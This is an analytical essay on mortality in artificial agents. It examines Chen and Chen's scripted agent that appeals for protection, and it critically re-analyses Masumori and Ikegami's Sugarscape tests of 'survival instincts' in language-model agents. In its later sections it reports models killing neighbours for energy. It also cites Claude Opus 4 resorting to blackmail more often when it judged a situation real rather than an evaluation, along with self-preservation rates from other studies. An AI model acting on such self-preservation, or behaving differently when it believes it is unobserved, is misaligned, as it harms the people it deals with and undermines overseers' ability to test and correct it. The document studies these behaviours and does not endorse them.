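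Keeling and Street argue that the character exists outside the model, arising between a user and one or more models as each side predicts the other. They consider it real because attributing beliefs and desires to it is the efficient way to predict the conversation. A solitary forager has no such partner, since the program that prints its energy level doesn't predict what it will do. Any character an agent had in this sense would have to develop through exchanges with its neighbours, and might fade if they died before the agent did.

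Beckmann and Butlin's reply to Birch is persuasive for a long conversation, but it relies on signals that do not carry over from one of the forager's steps to the next. Only text and an unchanged model persist between those steps. So a forager that lived for fifty steps and then died exists only if text can carry an agent forward, as Chalmers and, in a different way, Yoshizawa and Kanai allow.

### Ends that reset and ends that do not

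In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, a simulated robot may fall over thousands of times in training. Each fall ends an episode, and the next one starts with the robot upright again. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the end of a mortal agent, a terminal state beyond which the agent can foresee no continuation and from which no outside reset rescues it. They observe that most "terminal states" in existing simulators only lead to the next episode.

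One of these requirements can be met without the other. Suppose an experimenter tells the forager that death is final but secretly restores it afterward. The forager continues, though it could not have foreseen this. Now suppose the experimenter promises a backup but never makes one. The forager's death is final, though it had no reason to expect that. The model can respond only to what it has been told, so the secretly restored forager should behave like a mortal agent, and the one promised a backup should not.

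Christov-Moore and colleagues also treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, measured by the time and energy needed to undo a change. Taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to reverse, but smashing the jar is not. If the forager has a saved file, its death is more like removing the lid than smashing the jar. The death is then final only because the experimenter decides not to load the file. This let Chen and Chen start mortal and resetting versions of an agent from the same saved state.

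*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) formally defines a death-state as one in which an agent receives the same input at every later step, whatever it does. The agent dies when it enters that state. For an agent that maximises reward, the paper shows that an end to all further input is equivalent to a death-state with a reward of zero, so the agent avoids death only if it expects more than zero reward from living. The forager has no reward signal, so only the wording of the prompt and the model's training determine how bad zero energy is for it.

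An agent that is only interrupted, unlike one that dies, can learn from what happened to it. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares an agent stopped by engineers for repairs to a coma patient, who can infer on waking that time has passed. The restored forager can't infer that there was a gap, because its saved notes end at step 49 and its next turn is step 50.

### When the knowledge dies with the machine

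Geoffrey Hinton proposed a stricter kind of mortality in 2022. Ordinary digital computers keep software separate from hardware, so the same weights can run on any suitable machine, and Hinton called the knowledge in those weights immortal. In a mortal computation, the learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). One way to create such a computation is to let a system learn on components that all differ slightly, so that the learned values fit that particular device and would be useless on another.

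When a machine that computes where it stores data fails, its knowledge, behaviour and quirks are lost too. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, argue that this fragility is worth accepting. Moving data between a processor and separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic, and computing where the data is stored could avoid much of that power use. They also think intelligent behaviour is closely connected to surviving in an environment that could destroy the agent.

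The forager can die, but its death does not end the computation that runs it. Moving its model to one-of-a-kind hardware would change this only if the energy counter also controlled that hardware's power or upkeep. Even then, the notes would survive as text, and a replacement machine could read them but might use them differently.

### Naming what is mortal

In most experiments with these agents, including Masumori and Ikegami's, death ends the record of the agent's body, but the model controlling it keeps running unchanged. In OpenLife, run by Masumori and colleagues, the agent's diaries and signed memory records would also remain intact if its budget ran out. An experimenter who reports a death therefore needs to say what ended, whether a saved copy exists, and what the model was told about it.

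Transcripts alone will not provide this information. *Position* (2025), a paper against treating language-model agents as normal agents, argues that an individual agent is hard to identify from text alone. The two copies of the forager could write identical sentences about wanting to live, and only the program's records would show which body each sentence came from.

Behaviour can help distinguish between the candidates if the experiment sets them against each other. An experimenter could offer the forager 10 units of energy in exchange for erasing its notes. Accepting would preserve the body but destroy the memory. Yoshizawa and Kanai propose comparing an agent that has a copy of its own earlier state with one given equivalent memories that a third party wrote in different words. If the two agents behave alike in matters that concern themselves, that would support the view that the memories'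 present contents, not their history, determine such behaviour.

The choice of what to count as the agent can also reverse the interpretation of a result. Suppose one copy of the forager lets the other eat instead. It has sacrificed itself for another if the agent is the body record, but this is survival behaviour if the agent is the set of memories and goals that both copies share.

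## Controlled tests on a mortal agent whose speech is scripted

Ideally, a test of how mortality affects an agent's choices would compare two agents that differ only in whether they can die. Chen and Chen made this comparison, and several others like it, in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*. Their agent is a simulated individual that receives requests in English, loses a little health each time and dies when its health reaches zero. A statistical learner picks its actions and its words are scripted, so the design leaves out most of what makes language models interesting. But each link between request, choice, response and body is a separate piece of code, so the experimenters can cut one without changing the others.

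### Three conditions and six earlier systems

Chen and Chen use synthetic linguistic agency, or SLA, for the organisation of an artificial individual whose use of language helps to regulate its own bodily life. They define it as a conjunction:

```
SLA(x) = embodiment(x) AND linguistic participation(x) AND precariousness(x)
```

The terms come from Birhane and McGann and are recast as engineering criteria. Embodiment means that stored state and action affect each other, which Chen and Chen require of any body. Linguistic participation requires two parties that respond to each other's expressions and act differently afterwards. Precariousness requires that the individual's capacity to continue can fail, that its actions affect when this happens, and that its prospects shape its later behaviour. The same individual must meet every condition in the same exchanges, so a robot with a failing battery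 would not qualify by holding a conversation unrelated to its battery.

Chen and Chen use "linguistic" loosely enough that a news recommender passes the participation test: they treat its choice of articles as a linguistic act and the reader's clicks as the response. It fails overall because it has no body. SayCan, a mobile robot that carries out instructions in plain English, has a body but gets only partial credit for participation, because the person who gave the instruction does not go on to respond to the robot.

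Chen and Chen find six earlier systems that meet all the conditions. Five are simulated worlds in which language models can run the agents: *Survival Games* (2025), the DECIDE-SIM world of *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami's grid, *Why Are We Moral?* (2026) and a game called ALEM. The sixth is a pair of simulated agents that share food and use no words.

They seem to have applied the definition more loosely to some of these than to the systems they rejected. A version of the game Among Us gets only partial credit for precariousness because elimination is one event in a contest the team is trying to win. The same could be said of ALEM, a teamwork benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026). Teammates in ALEM can revive an agent that goes down, and teams run by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged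 6.9 revivals. The main score is the share of possible achievements that a team unlocks, and many of the models stayed alive for long episodes while achieving little.

The food-sharing agents come from *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025). Only one of the two can reach food, and if either stays low on energy for ten steps in a row, the program resets the world. Each agent's "expression" is a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy. In the simplest version, the hungry partner has no actions, so it cannot respond to anything the other agent expresses. Chen and Chen exclude a series of escape-room games partly because the same roles reappear after a death, and a reset world has much the same problem. By that stricter reading, I would count ALEM and the food-sharing pair as partial cases.

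### A body that only wears out

Chen and Chen's Embodied Mortal Agent begins with 350 units of health and never regains any. In each encounter, a partner program makes a request, and the agent takes one of four actions. It can refuse in silence, refuse while appealing for protection, answer while appealing to its own vulnerability, or answer and ask for protection as a fair return. Unless the agent stayed silent, the partner then either protects it or lets the encounter reduce its health.

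Every damaging event follows one rule:

```
h_next = max(0, h - b × f(h) × (1 + noise))
f(h)   = 1 + (1 - h/350)
```

Here h is health and b is the base damage of the event. The noise has a standard deviation of 10% and never exceeds 30%. The damage multiplier f is the body's fragility, which rises from 1 at full health towards 2 near death. Silence has a base damage of 0, refusing with an appeal has 0.25, and either kind of answer has 1.75. Each encounter also brings four ageing events, each with a base damage of 1. Protection cancels the ageing but not the damage from the action.

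To compare outcomes, Chen and Chen borrow an idea from engineering, the remaining useful life of a machine. Their version, Reference-RUL, is the number of rounds the agent could expect to last if it stayed silent from now on and nobody protected it:

```
R(0) = 0
R(h) = 1/4 + expected R(health after one ageing event)
```

There are four ageing events in a round, so each counts as a quarter of a round. Without the noise, the equations give about 61 rounds for an agent at full health.

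### Reward as remaining life

The agent's reward descends from a theory about animals. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived it from the state of the body instead:

```
D(H)   = (sum over i of |h*_i - h_i|^n)^(1/m)
reward = D(H before) - D(H after)
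```

H is a list of bodily quantities such as temperature and glucose, and each h* is the ideal value, or setpoint, of one of them. The drive D measures how far the body is from its setpoints, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer. Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an animal gives less weight to later rewards, the behaviour that maximises reward also minimises deviations from the setpoints over time. In one simulation the agent learned, as laboratory animals do, to warm itself when it met a cue that came before a dose of ethanol, which lowers body temperature.

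Chen and Chen keep this scheme but measure the drive in lost life:

```
D(h)   = R(350) - R(h)
reward = R(h after) - R(h before)
```

Since health never rises, the agent can't return to a setpoint as a fed animal can. Even in a protected encounter, it loses some health by making the appeal. Every reward is therefore negative, and the agent can only seek smaller losses.

With suitable values of m and n, Keramati and Gutkin's equations make the same meal more rewarding to a hungrier animal, as experiments with rats suggest it should be. But nothing in Chen and Chen's agent corresponds to growing hunger. An unprotected round uses up one round of expected life by definition, so protection is worth about one round whether the body is fresh or worn.

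Without discounting, this reward adds up to the same total over a whole life however the agent behaves, because every life begins at about 61 rounds and ends at zero. Keramati and Gutkin showed that discounting solves a similar problem. Chen and Chen's planner avoids this one by looking only one encounter ahead and taking the action with the highest expected R. The planner therefore has a built-in preference for a longer life and no competing goal. These experiments can show how such a preference operates through speech, but not an agent acquiring one.

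### Learning which partners will help

The agent knows its own body's rules from the start but has to learn how partners behave. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "partially model-based" problem. Their example is that we can predict when we will be hungry even in a town where we don't know the restaurants.

Requests reach the learner as vectors, lists of numbers that place similarly phrased texts close together. The vectors come from StyleDistance, a model that Patel, Zhu and colleagues (*StyleDistance*, 2024) trained to represent the style of a text and ignore its subject. They started from roberta-base, a small language model, and trained it partly on near-identical sentences that differed in one of 40 features of style. The system therefore contains a language model of a kind, but that model only converts requests into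 vectors and has no part in choosing the action.

When a new request comes in, the learner looks back at earlier encounters and gives each a weight according to how similar the phrasing was:

```
weight = exp(-distance² / (2 × 0.05²))
```

An earlier request with identical phrasing counts as one piece of evidence, while one at a distance of 0.1 counts as about 0.14 and one at 0.15 as about 0.01. The weighted counts of protection and refusal, each starting at one, determine a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value of an unknown probability is. A silent refusal adds to neither count because the agent never finds out what the partner would have done.

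The learner first bases this estimate on its encounters with other partners, then adjusts it for what the present partner has done. The general estimate counts as only half an encounter, so a single encounter with the present partner outweighs it. Suppose the agent has learned from other partners to expect protection 80% of the time. If the present partner has once declined to protect it after the same action and phrasing, the estimate falls to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 1), or about 27%.

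The agent chooses actions by Thompson sampling. It draws a probability at random from each curve and takes the action that looks best on those draws, rather than relying only on its best estimate. Actions with little evidence have wide curves, so they sometimes look best and the agent tries them.

### One encounter in numbers

Suppose an agent at full health receives a polite request, and the random draws give it the chances of protection shown here. These chances are invented, but the costs are Chen and Chen's, without the noise.

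| Action | Cost of acting | Chance of protection | Expected loss of health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse in silence | 0 | none | 4.02 |
| Refuse and appeal | 0.25 | 30% | 3.06 |
| Answer and appeal | 1.75 | 80% | 2.56 |
| Answer and propose an exchange | 1.75 | 45% | 3.97 |

Silence would lower the agent's health by slightly more than 4 units, because each ageing event makes its body a little more fragile. The agent answers and appeals. If the partner protects it, its health falls to 348.25. If not, the four ageing events follow and its health falls to about 344.2. Either way, the encounter enters the agent's history and affects its next estimate.

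The published equations also show how likely protection must be for speaking to leave the agent better off, although Chen and Chen do not report this calculation. Protection saves about 4 units at full health. An appeal uses 0.25 units, so it is better than silence if the chance of protection is above 0.25/4, or about 6%. An answer uses 1.75 units, so the chance must be above 1.75/4, or about 44%. To be better than a bare appeal, an answer must raise the chance of protection by about 37 percentage points.

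The agents' behaviour fits these figures. Silence is the best choice only when an appeal has almost no chance of succeeding, and adult agents in the first population kept silent in 2.6% of rounds. They answered in 70% and refused and made an appeal in the rest.

### Why health hardly affects the choice

The thresholds barely shift as the body wears out, because a given event raises fragility by the same proportion at every level of health. An event with base damage b removes b × f units of health, where f is the agent's current fragility, and this loss raises fragility to f × (1 + b/350). The agent dies when fragility reaches 2, so an answer ages the body as much as 1.75 ageing events do, whatever the agent's health. At 175 units of health, silence removes about 6 units and an answer about 2.6, and the threshold is still about 44%.

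Chen and Chen used a transplant test to measure how health influences an agent's actions. They took an agent that had lived through 60 encounters and set its health first to a level that gave it 50 expected rounds left, then to one that gave it a single expected round. They kept its history, the request and the partner the same. They compared the two sets of action probabilities by total-variation distance, which is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Then they subtracted the distance for a "body-blind" version that always plans as if it had 50 rounds left.

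The result was 0.052 in one population of 200 agents and 0.051 in another. Health therefore influences the choice, but cutting an agent's remaining life from 50 rounds to one changes only about 5% of its choices. The second population used the same code and settings with different random numbers. The agreement between the two rules out chance as the explanation, but a programming error or an unusual parameter would have affected both.

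The effect is this small mostly because the thresholds are nearly constant. The rule fails in the last round, however, so the effect should appear there. Suppose a bare appeal has a 20% chance of winning protection and an answer has a 50% chance. With a long life ahead, the appeal is better, because the answer uses up more life than its higher chance of success is worth. With one round left, an unprotected agent will die however much it used, so the amount matters only if protection comes. The answer is then better, because it offers a 50% chance of keeping about 0.56 of a round, while the appeal offers a 20% chance of keeping about 0.94.

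With two rounds left, by contrast, the ordinary thresholds should still roughly hold. Another of Chen and Chen's experiments compares 50 rounds with two, measured against control agents that ignore health, and finds a difference of only 0.016 to 0.017. This small difference probably arises because the measure counts whole ageing events, so near death even a small loss of health can determine whether another occurs.

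The 5% results from one modelling decision, so it is a poor guide to how much mortality matters in general. If answering had used 1.75 units regardless of health, the threshold would have fallen from 44% in a fresh body to about 22% in one near death, and health would have had far more influence. As built, the agent largely lacks adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense, because its behaviour barely changes as death approaches.

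### What a history of encounters adds

The agent's past has a much larger effect. Half of the agents in each population spent their first 60 encounters among partners that tended to protect an agent if it answered a polite request with an appeal and a businesslike request with an offer of exchange. Chen and Chen reversed the pattern for the other half. They then gave all the agents new requests from unfamiliar partners, with each request phrased both ways.

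The agents in the two populations had learned opposite habits. At birth, the two kinds of answer were equally likely. Later, when agents answered, the probability of the kind that was right in their own population was higher by about 0.20 to 0.22. A third population, whose partners followed no such pattern, developed no common preference.

To check that the agents had learned from the link between phrasing and outcome, Chen and Chen shuffled the phrasing vectors among the remembered encounters and left the rest of the memory unchanged. The difference was larger with intact histories than with shuffled ones, by 0.229 in one population and 0.236 in the other. That gap is as large as the learned habit itself, so shuffling removed essentially all of it. This is the most persuasive of the experiments because the agents could have failed it. However, they had to learn only what politeness predicted,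 not how to detect it, because "Usage of Polite Tone" is among the 40 features on which Patel and colleagues trained the encoder.

The agent and its partner also influenced each other. Rephrasing a request from polite to businesslike shifted the agent's action probabilities by a distance of 0.125 to 0.138. To test the other direction, Chen and Chen forced an agent to give either the locally right kind of answer or the wrong one. The right one raised the chance of protection by 0.340 and 0.331 in the two populations. We can learn little from the size of this second effect, because Chen and Chen wrote the partners' preferences into the simulation as probabilities. The effect does confirm that the agent's speech affects the partner and that the partner's response affects the agent's body.

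A more demanding test paired each agent with a partner that broke the pattern the agent had grown up with. Over 20 encounters, agents that could learn about this particular partner came to have a 0.356 to 0.377 higher probability of choosing the right action than agents with only general experience. They also lived 3.1 to 3.4 rounds longer.

Longer life is also the main result under ordinary conditions. Chen and Chen let the adult agents continue until they died and compared them with versions that lumped all partners and phrasings together. The full learners lasted 1.44 rounds longer in the first population and 1.55 rounds longer in the second, a gain of 5% to 6% on roughly 27 rounds.

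The paper reports this gain alongside the health transplant, under a heading about the body's control of the agent's choices. But the comparison removes the agent's social knowledge and leaves its knowledge of its own health intact, so the extra rounds measure the value of knowing one's partners. No body-blind agent was run until it died, and the near-constant thresholds suggest that one would have lasted almost as long as the full learner.

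Even the social gain is smaller when the full learners are compared with agents that always took the single action that worked best for their population. Those agents died only 0.85 to 0.97 rounds sooner than the full learners. The lumping version therefore did worse than a rule without learning, although the experimenters needed hindsight to pick that rule.

### Damage that lasts and damage that resets

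The experiment that tests mortality most directly runs three versions of each adult agent from the same saved state. The mortal version accumulates damage until it dies. The second takes the same damage each round, but the program restores its health before the next request. The third never loses health. All three keep their memories, continue to learn, and face the same requests, partners and random events.

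An agent that cannot run down needs something else to pursue, so Chen and Chen gave the second and third versions a score:

```
score = 4 if protected, otherwise 0; minus the cost of the action
```

The deductions are again 0, 0.25 and 1.75 points. An appeal therefore raises the expected score if the chance of protection exceeds 6.25%, and an answer does so if the chance exceeds 43.75%. These thresholds are almost exactly the mortal agent's, so an agent collecting points and an agent prolonging its life should make nearly the same choices. They did, and the effect of health on choice differed by only 0.016 to 0.017 between them. Although the experiment was not designed to test this, it shows that an observer who saw only the actions would have great trouble telling which agent could die.

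Chen and Chen then found that giving the locally right kind of answer raised the chance of protection by 0.297 in the first population and 0.305 in the second. For agents whose bodies could suffer damage, it also raised expected life at the end of the round, by 0.297 and 0.305 rounds. The figures match because protection is worth one round by definition, so the second measurement repeats the first in different units.

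At the start of the next round, the mortal agents still had the benefit. For the agents with restored health, the benefit was exactly zero, with a confidence interval from zero to zero, because the program had just reset their health to the same number. One of the criteria Chen and Chen had set in advance for interpreting the experiment was that effects on the next round appear only in the mortal version, and the code guaranteed that this criterion would be met.

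The zero is a useful check that the reset worked, but it can't count as a discovery about precariousness. The distinction behind the result is sound, since an event can hurt an agent now without changing what the agent will be able to do later.

Agents with restored health kept the habits of their upbringing at about the same strength, although social learning could have collapsed once damage stopped lasting. They also still benefited from knowing their partners, gaining 5.8 extra points over 40 rounds in one population and 4.6 in the other. At 4 points for each act of protection, those gains are equivalent to about 1.5 and 1.2 rounds. Over the same period, the same knowledge gave the mortal agents 1.3 and 1.0 extra rounds of life.

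### How far the results reach

Chen and Chen conclude that their agent has synthetic linguistic agency "under our operational definition", and it meets that definition. They built each of the conditions into the program, and the interventions confirm that the parts are connected as designed. These tests are useful because the program keeps a plea, a memory of past kindness and a low energy reading in separate parts of the code. In a world run by language models, all three reach the controller in one block of text, and it is difficult to change one without changing how the model processes the others.

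The drawback is that the results don't transfer to language models. A language model that begs for protection might be imitating human pleas, following a hint in its prompt or predicting what a listener will do. Only prediction can explain the pleas of Chen and Chen's agent, because its controller was never exposed to human ones. The agent is evidence that strategic appeals for protection require neither fear nor skill with words.

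The researchers list several limits. All the evidence comes from one configuration in one scripted social world, and they have not varied the settings, the partners, the body or the learning method. The body has a single quantity, which only declines, and the agent knows its rules perfectly. Real bodies recover, have several needs at once and give uncertain signals. The four actions and fixed set of sentences do not allow for promises, misunderstandings or repair. The experiments had no human participants.

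Chen and Chen also distinguish their agent from those with stronger kinds of mortality. Unlike a self-producing system, it does not make or repair its own parts, and it dies only inside a simulation. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe a deeper vulnerability, where the world can alter an agent's sensors, its way of choosing and its means of acting, but low health changes none of these in Chen and Chen's agent.

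Chen and Chen propose to move the agent into a low-risk physical body in which some damage is irreversible and maintenance uses real resources. They also plan to study whether people will maintain such an agent or accept its refusals. In a public version already online, each visitor meets an agent that keeps its damage and history between encounters, but they do not count those visits as data.

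## The Sugarscape test for a survival instinct

Unlike Chen and Chen, who built a preference for a longer life into their agent's planner, Masumori and Ikegami wrote no such preference into their program and tested whether agents run by language models would try to stay alive anyway. Their August 2025 paper presents the results as the first empirical evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in language-model agents. The published prompts and tables are detailed enough to check that conclusion, but they support a narrower one.

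### From a fixed rule to a menu

The test's world comes from Sugarscape, a simulation that Epstein and Axtell (1996) described in *Growing Artificial Societies*. Its agents live on a landscape of sugar and all follow the same movement rule, which is to look as far as they can, go to the spot with the most sugar, and eat it. Each agent burns sugar at its own metabolic rate and dies when it has none left. With a few additions, the simulation produced some recognisable social patterns. Seasons led to migration and hibernation, and a landscape with two sugar peaks produced two tribes that spread into the lowlands and fought there. Epstein and Axtell had written the pursuit of sugar into the movement rule, so it was not one of their findings.

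Masumori and Ikegami kept the grid, the food and the starvation but replaced the rule with a language model that chooses from a set of actions. On each turn the model makes one of four moves, stays put, or reproduces, which uses 150 units of energy. It can also message a neighbour, give it energy or attack it. The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google.

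### What the agents read

The prompt contains no instruction to survive, and Masumori and Ikegami rest much of their case on this. But it refers to life and death repeatedly. It states that an agent dies when its energy runs out, and it lists the option to "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy". Every turn, a status report gives the agent's age as "steps survived" and lists its parent, its descendants and any agents that have attacked it. The model must also write down the agent's thoughts and feelings before choosing an action, so any fear or resolve it expresses becomes part of the basis for that choice.

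The prompt doesn't mention any other purpose either. The model has to work out what a good turn would be, and energy is almost the only thing in the description that can go well or badly, so staying alive is the obvious guess. The experiments can therefore show that a model infers from such a description that it ought to survive. A survival instinct would be present however the experimenters described the situation, so showing one requires evidence from more than one description.

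In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack". They report comparable behaviour but give no figures. In a later experiment, they added one sentence to the prompt, which had a much larger effect.

### Foraging and reproduction

In the simplest experiment, a single agent was alone on the grid for 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami described its surroundings either as a list of relative coordinates or as a map made of text characters. With coordinates, the agents collected two to three times as much energy as with the map, and GPT-4.1 ended with nearly 3,000 units. The agents also travelled long distances more often than a random walker would.

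A random walker is easy to beat. The 1996 rule would beat it too, and would have been a better comparison because it forages well without any claim to an instinct. GPT-4.1 also stored an oddly large amount of energy for an animal feeding itself. Two hundred moves at 2 units each use at most 400 units, and the agent gathered about seven times that, which looks as much like a player running up a score as an animal feeding itself. In a later, crowded world, GPT-4.1-mini agents did settle down once they had plenty of energy and the population limit stopped them from reproducing, while GPT-4o agents kept roaming.

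Masumori and Ikegami used only GPT-4o-mini for the reproduction experiment, because model calls cost more as the population grows. They disabled attacks and sharing. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps with few deaths, and the paper suggests "intrinsic reproductive drives". But "reproduce" was one of the six actions offered to the agents, and the status report listed descendants. The result also fits poorly with self-preservation. Most agents reproduced as soon as they had about 150 units of energy, the amount reproduction uses up, so the typical parent gave up nearly all its energy for an offspring, though the rules mentioned no benefit to the parent. Parents could survive this because food was plentiful.

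The paper also reports that the agents' reproduction follows Taylor's law, a pattern in biological populations where the variance of a quantity rises as a power of its mean. Here the quantity was an agent's energy when it reproduced, and the fitted power was 1.80. The experiment's design favours a relation of this kind because no agent can reproduce with less than 150 units of energy. An agent whose average is close to 150 has little room to vary, while one with a high average has a lot. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that the agents have a lifelike drive.

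### Two agents and no food

The best-known result comes from the trials in which an agent apologised before attacking, as quoted earlier. Each of the two agents began with 20 units of energy and used 1 unit a turn when standing still, so it could last about 20 turns without moving. If it immediately killed the other and took all its energy, it could last about 40.

GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead gave energy to its neighbour in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami describe this as putting the other agent's survival first, although both agents began with equally little energy and a gift only moved the shortage to the giver.

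No food was ever going to appear, so an attack could only postpone the attacker's death. The agents had no way of knowing this, and the system prompt, which the paper describes as common to all the experiments, includes the line "There are energy sources (E) on the grid". In many trials the pair searched together until both starved. Searching together was a sensible plan given the information they had, so the fact that these agents didn't kill doesn't show that they lacked an interest in survival.

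One of the printed transcripts also makes the attack figures harder to interpret. The agent justifies its attack partly by saying that its neighbour "has already attacked me". According to the prompt, attacking kills, and the paper does not explain how this agent survived. At least some of the violence was apparently retaliation rather than the killing of a harmless neighbour for its energy.

### "You are a player in a simulation game"

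Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the trials with that sentence added to the prompt, keeping the energy, the grid and the rule about death the same. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%.

The paper gives percentages but not the number of trials, which can be worked out as six. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. Claude Sonnet 4 made an average of 0.333 gifts per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is exactly what six trials give if one contains two gifts and the rest none. The results in whole trials are as follows.

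| Model | Attacks, default prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Sharing, default prompt | Sharing, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
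| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its aggression "may reflect genuine survival instincts". The reasoning seems to be that if GPT-4o had treated the scenario as a game all along, the extra sentence would have added no new information and the model's behaviour would have stayed the same. Since it did change, on this reasoning the model must have been treating the original scenario as a real threat.

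This reasoning has some support. Many games reward killing an opponent, so a model that was playing along might have attacked more once it had permission to play. Researchers have also found that misconduct is more common when a model believes a situation is real. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the samples where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in an evaluation. But the experimenters didn't assign those beliefs, so whatever led the model to suspect a test may also have kept it from blackmail. When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in an evaluation, self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%.

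The rival explanation is that the prompt's wording selects the behaviour. Human writing contains both desperate survivors who kill for food and players who cooperate, and a short prompt can steer a model towards either. On this view, 83.3% and 16.7% are GPT-4o's attack rates under particular prompts, and neither is its true rate. The sharing results fit this explanation. GPT-4o-mini never shared under the default prompt but shared in half of the trials as a "player", which is hard to explain as a self-preservation instinct switching off.

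However, wording does not affect every model equally. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini in their own version of Sugarscape, gave each agent a numerical "gene", and told the agents that a larger genetic difference makes aggression more likely. Genetic difference explained less than 0.1% of the variation in the agents' decisions to attack. The rival explanation can therefore be right only if some models barely respond to a direct hint about aggression while others respond to a passing remark about a game.

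I don't think the framing experiment can show whether the models have a survival instinct or are treating the scenario as a strategic game, because an instinct is compatible with any result. GPT-4o attacked less when it was called a "player", which Masumori and Ikegami interpret as a sign of a genuine instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials whether or not it was called a player, and they suggest that some models treat the scenario as a strategic game. But a model with a strong enough instinct would also attack just as often under either description. The experiment would have been more informative if they had named in advance a result that would count against an instinct.

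### What six trials can show

With six trials per cell, even a large difference may be luck. Fisher's exact test measures this by holding the total number of attacks fixed and counting the ways they could have fallen. GPT-4o attacked in six of its twelve trials, five under one prompt and one under the other:

```
ways to choose 6 attack trials out of 12:   924
splits of 5-1 or 6-0, in either direction:  2 × (36 + 1) = 74
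p = 74 / 924 = 0.08
```

If the added sentence made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would still occur about 8% of the time, too often to meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 83.3% attack rate is itself imprecise, since five attacks in six trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to above 99%.

Adding the other models strengthens the evidence slightly. Only three of them ever attacked, so only those three can show a change in attacks. If we apply the same counting method to all of them at once, keeping each model's own total fixed, the p-value is about 0.04. This result depends on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which the paper's table and text disagree. In the table, its attack rate is 50% under the default prompt and 0% under the "game" prompt, a drop like GPT-4o's. In the text, Masumori and Ikegami write that it showed "the opposite pattern"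 and eliminated aggression only under the default prompt. If the text is right and the two figures in the table are swapped, the totals across all models become eight attacks under the default prompt and seven under the "game" prompt, and no general effect of the game framing remains.

The evidence for differences between models is stronger. GPT-4o attacked in five default trials and GPT-4.1 in none, which gives a p-value of about 0.015, though this should be discounted somewhat because the pair is the most extreme among eight models. Five of the models made no attacks in 60 trials across both prompts. This is hard to reconcile with an instinct that all models absorb from human text, unless the instinct can produce opposite behaviors. Masumori and Ikegami accept that it can, and count self-preservation, care for others and reproduction all as survival-oriented. That category would include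 almost anything an agent could do with energy except ignore it.

Their table doesn't support their further conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they class among the larger models, never attacked. Under the default prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Treasure behind the poison

In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami instructed each agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe in one condition, but in the other, poison lay across it and the prompt included the warning "if you step on a poison zone, you will die soon". The percentages and standard deviations suggest that there were again six trials.

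| Model | Complied, safe route | Complied, poison | Average cells north, safe route | Average cells north, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 14.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 14.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
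| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 14.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 13.8 | 6.2 |

Compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4o-mini also ended at 33.3%, but it had complied only 50% of the time on the safe route, so its drop was a single trial. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate is 83.3% here, although the caption of the figure showing the agents' paths lists it as "100% success".

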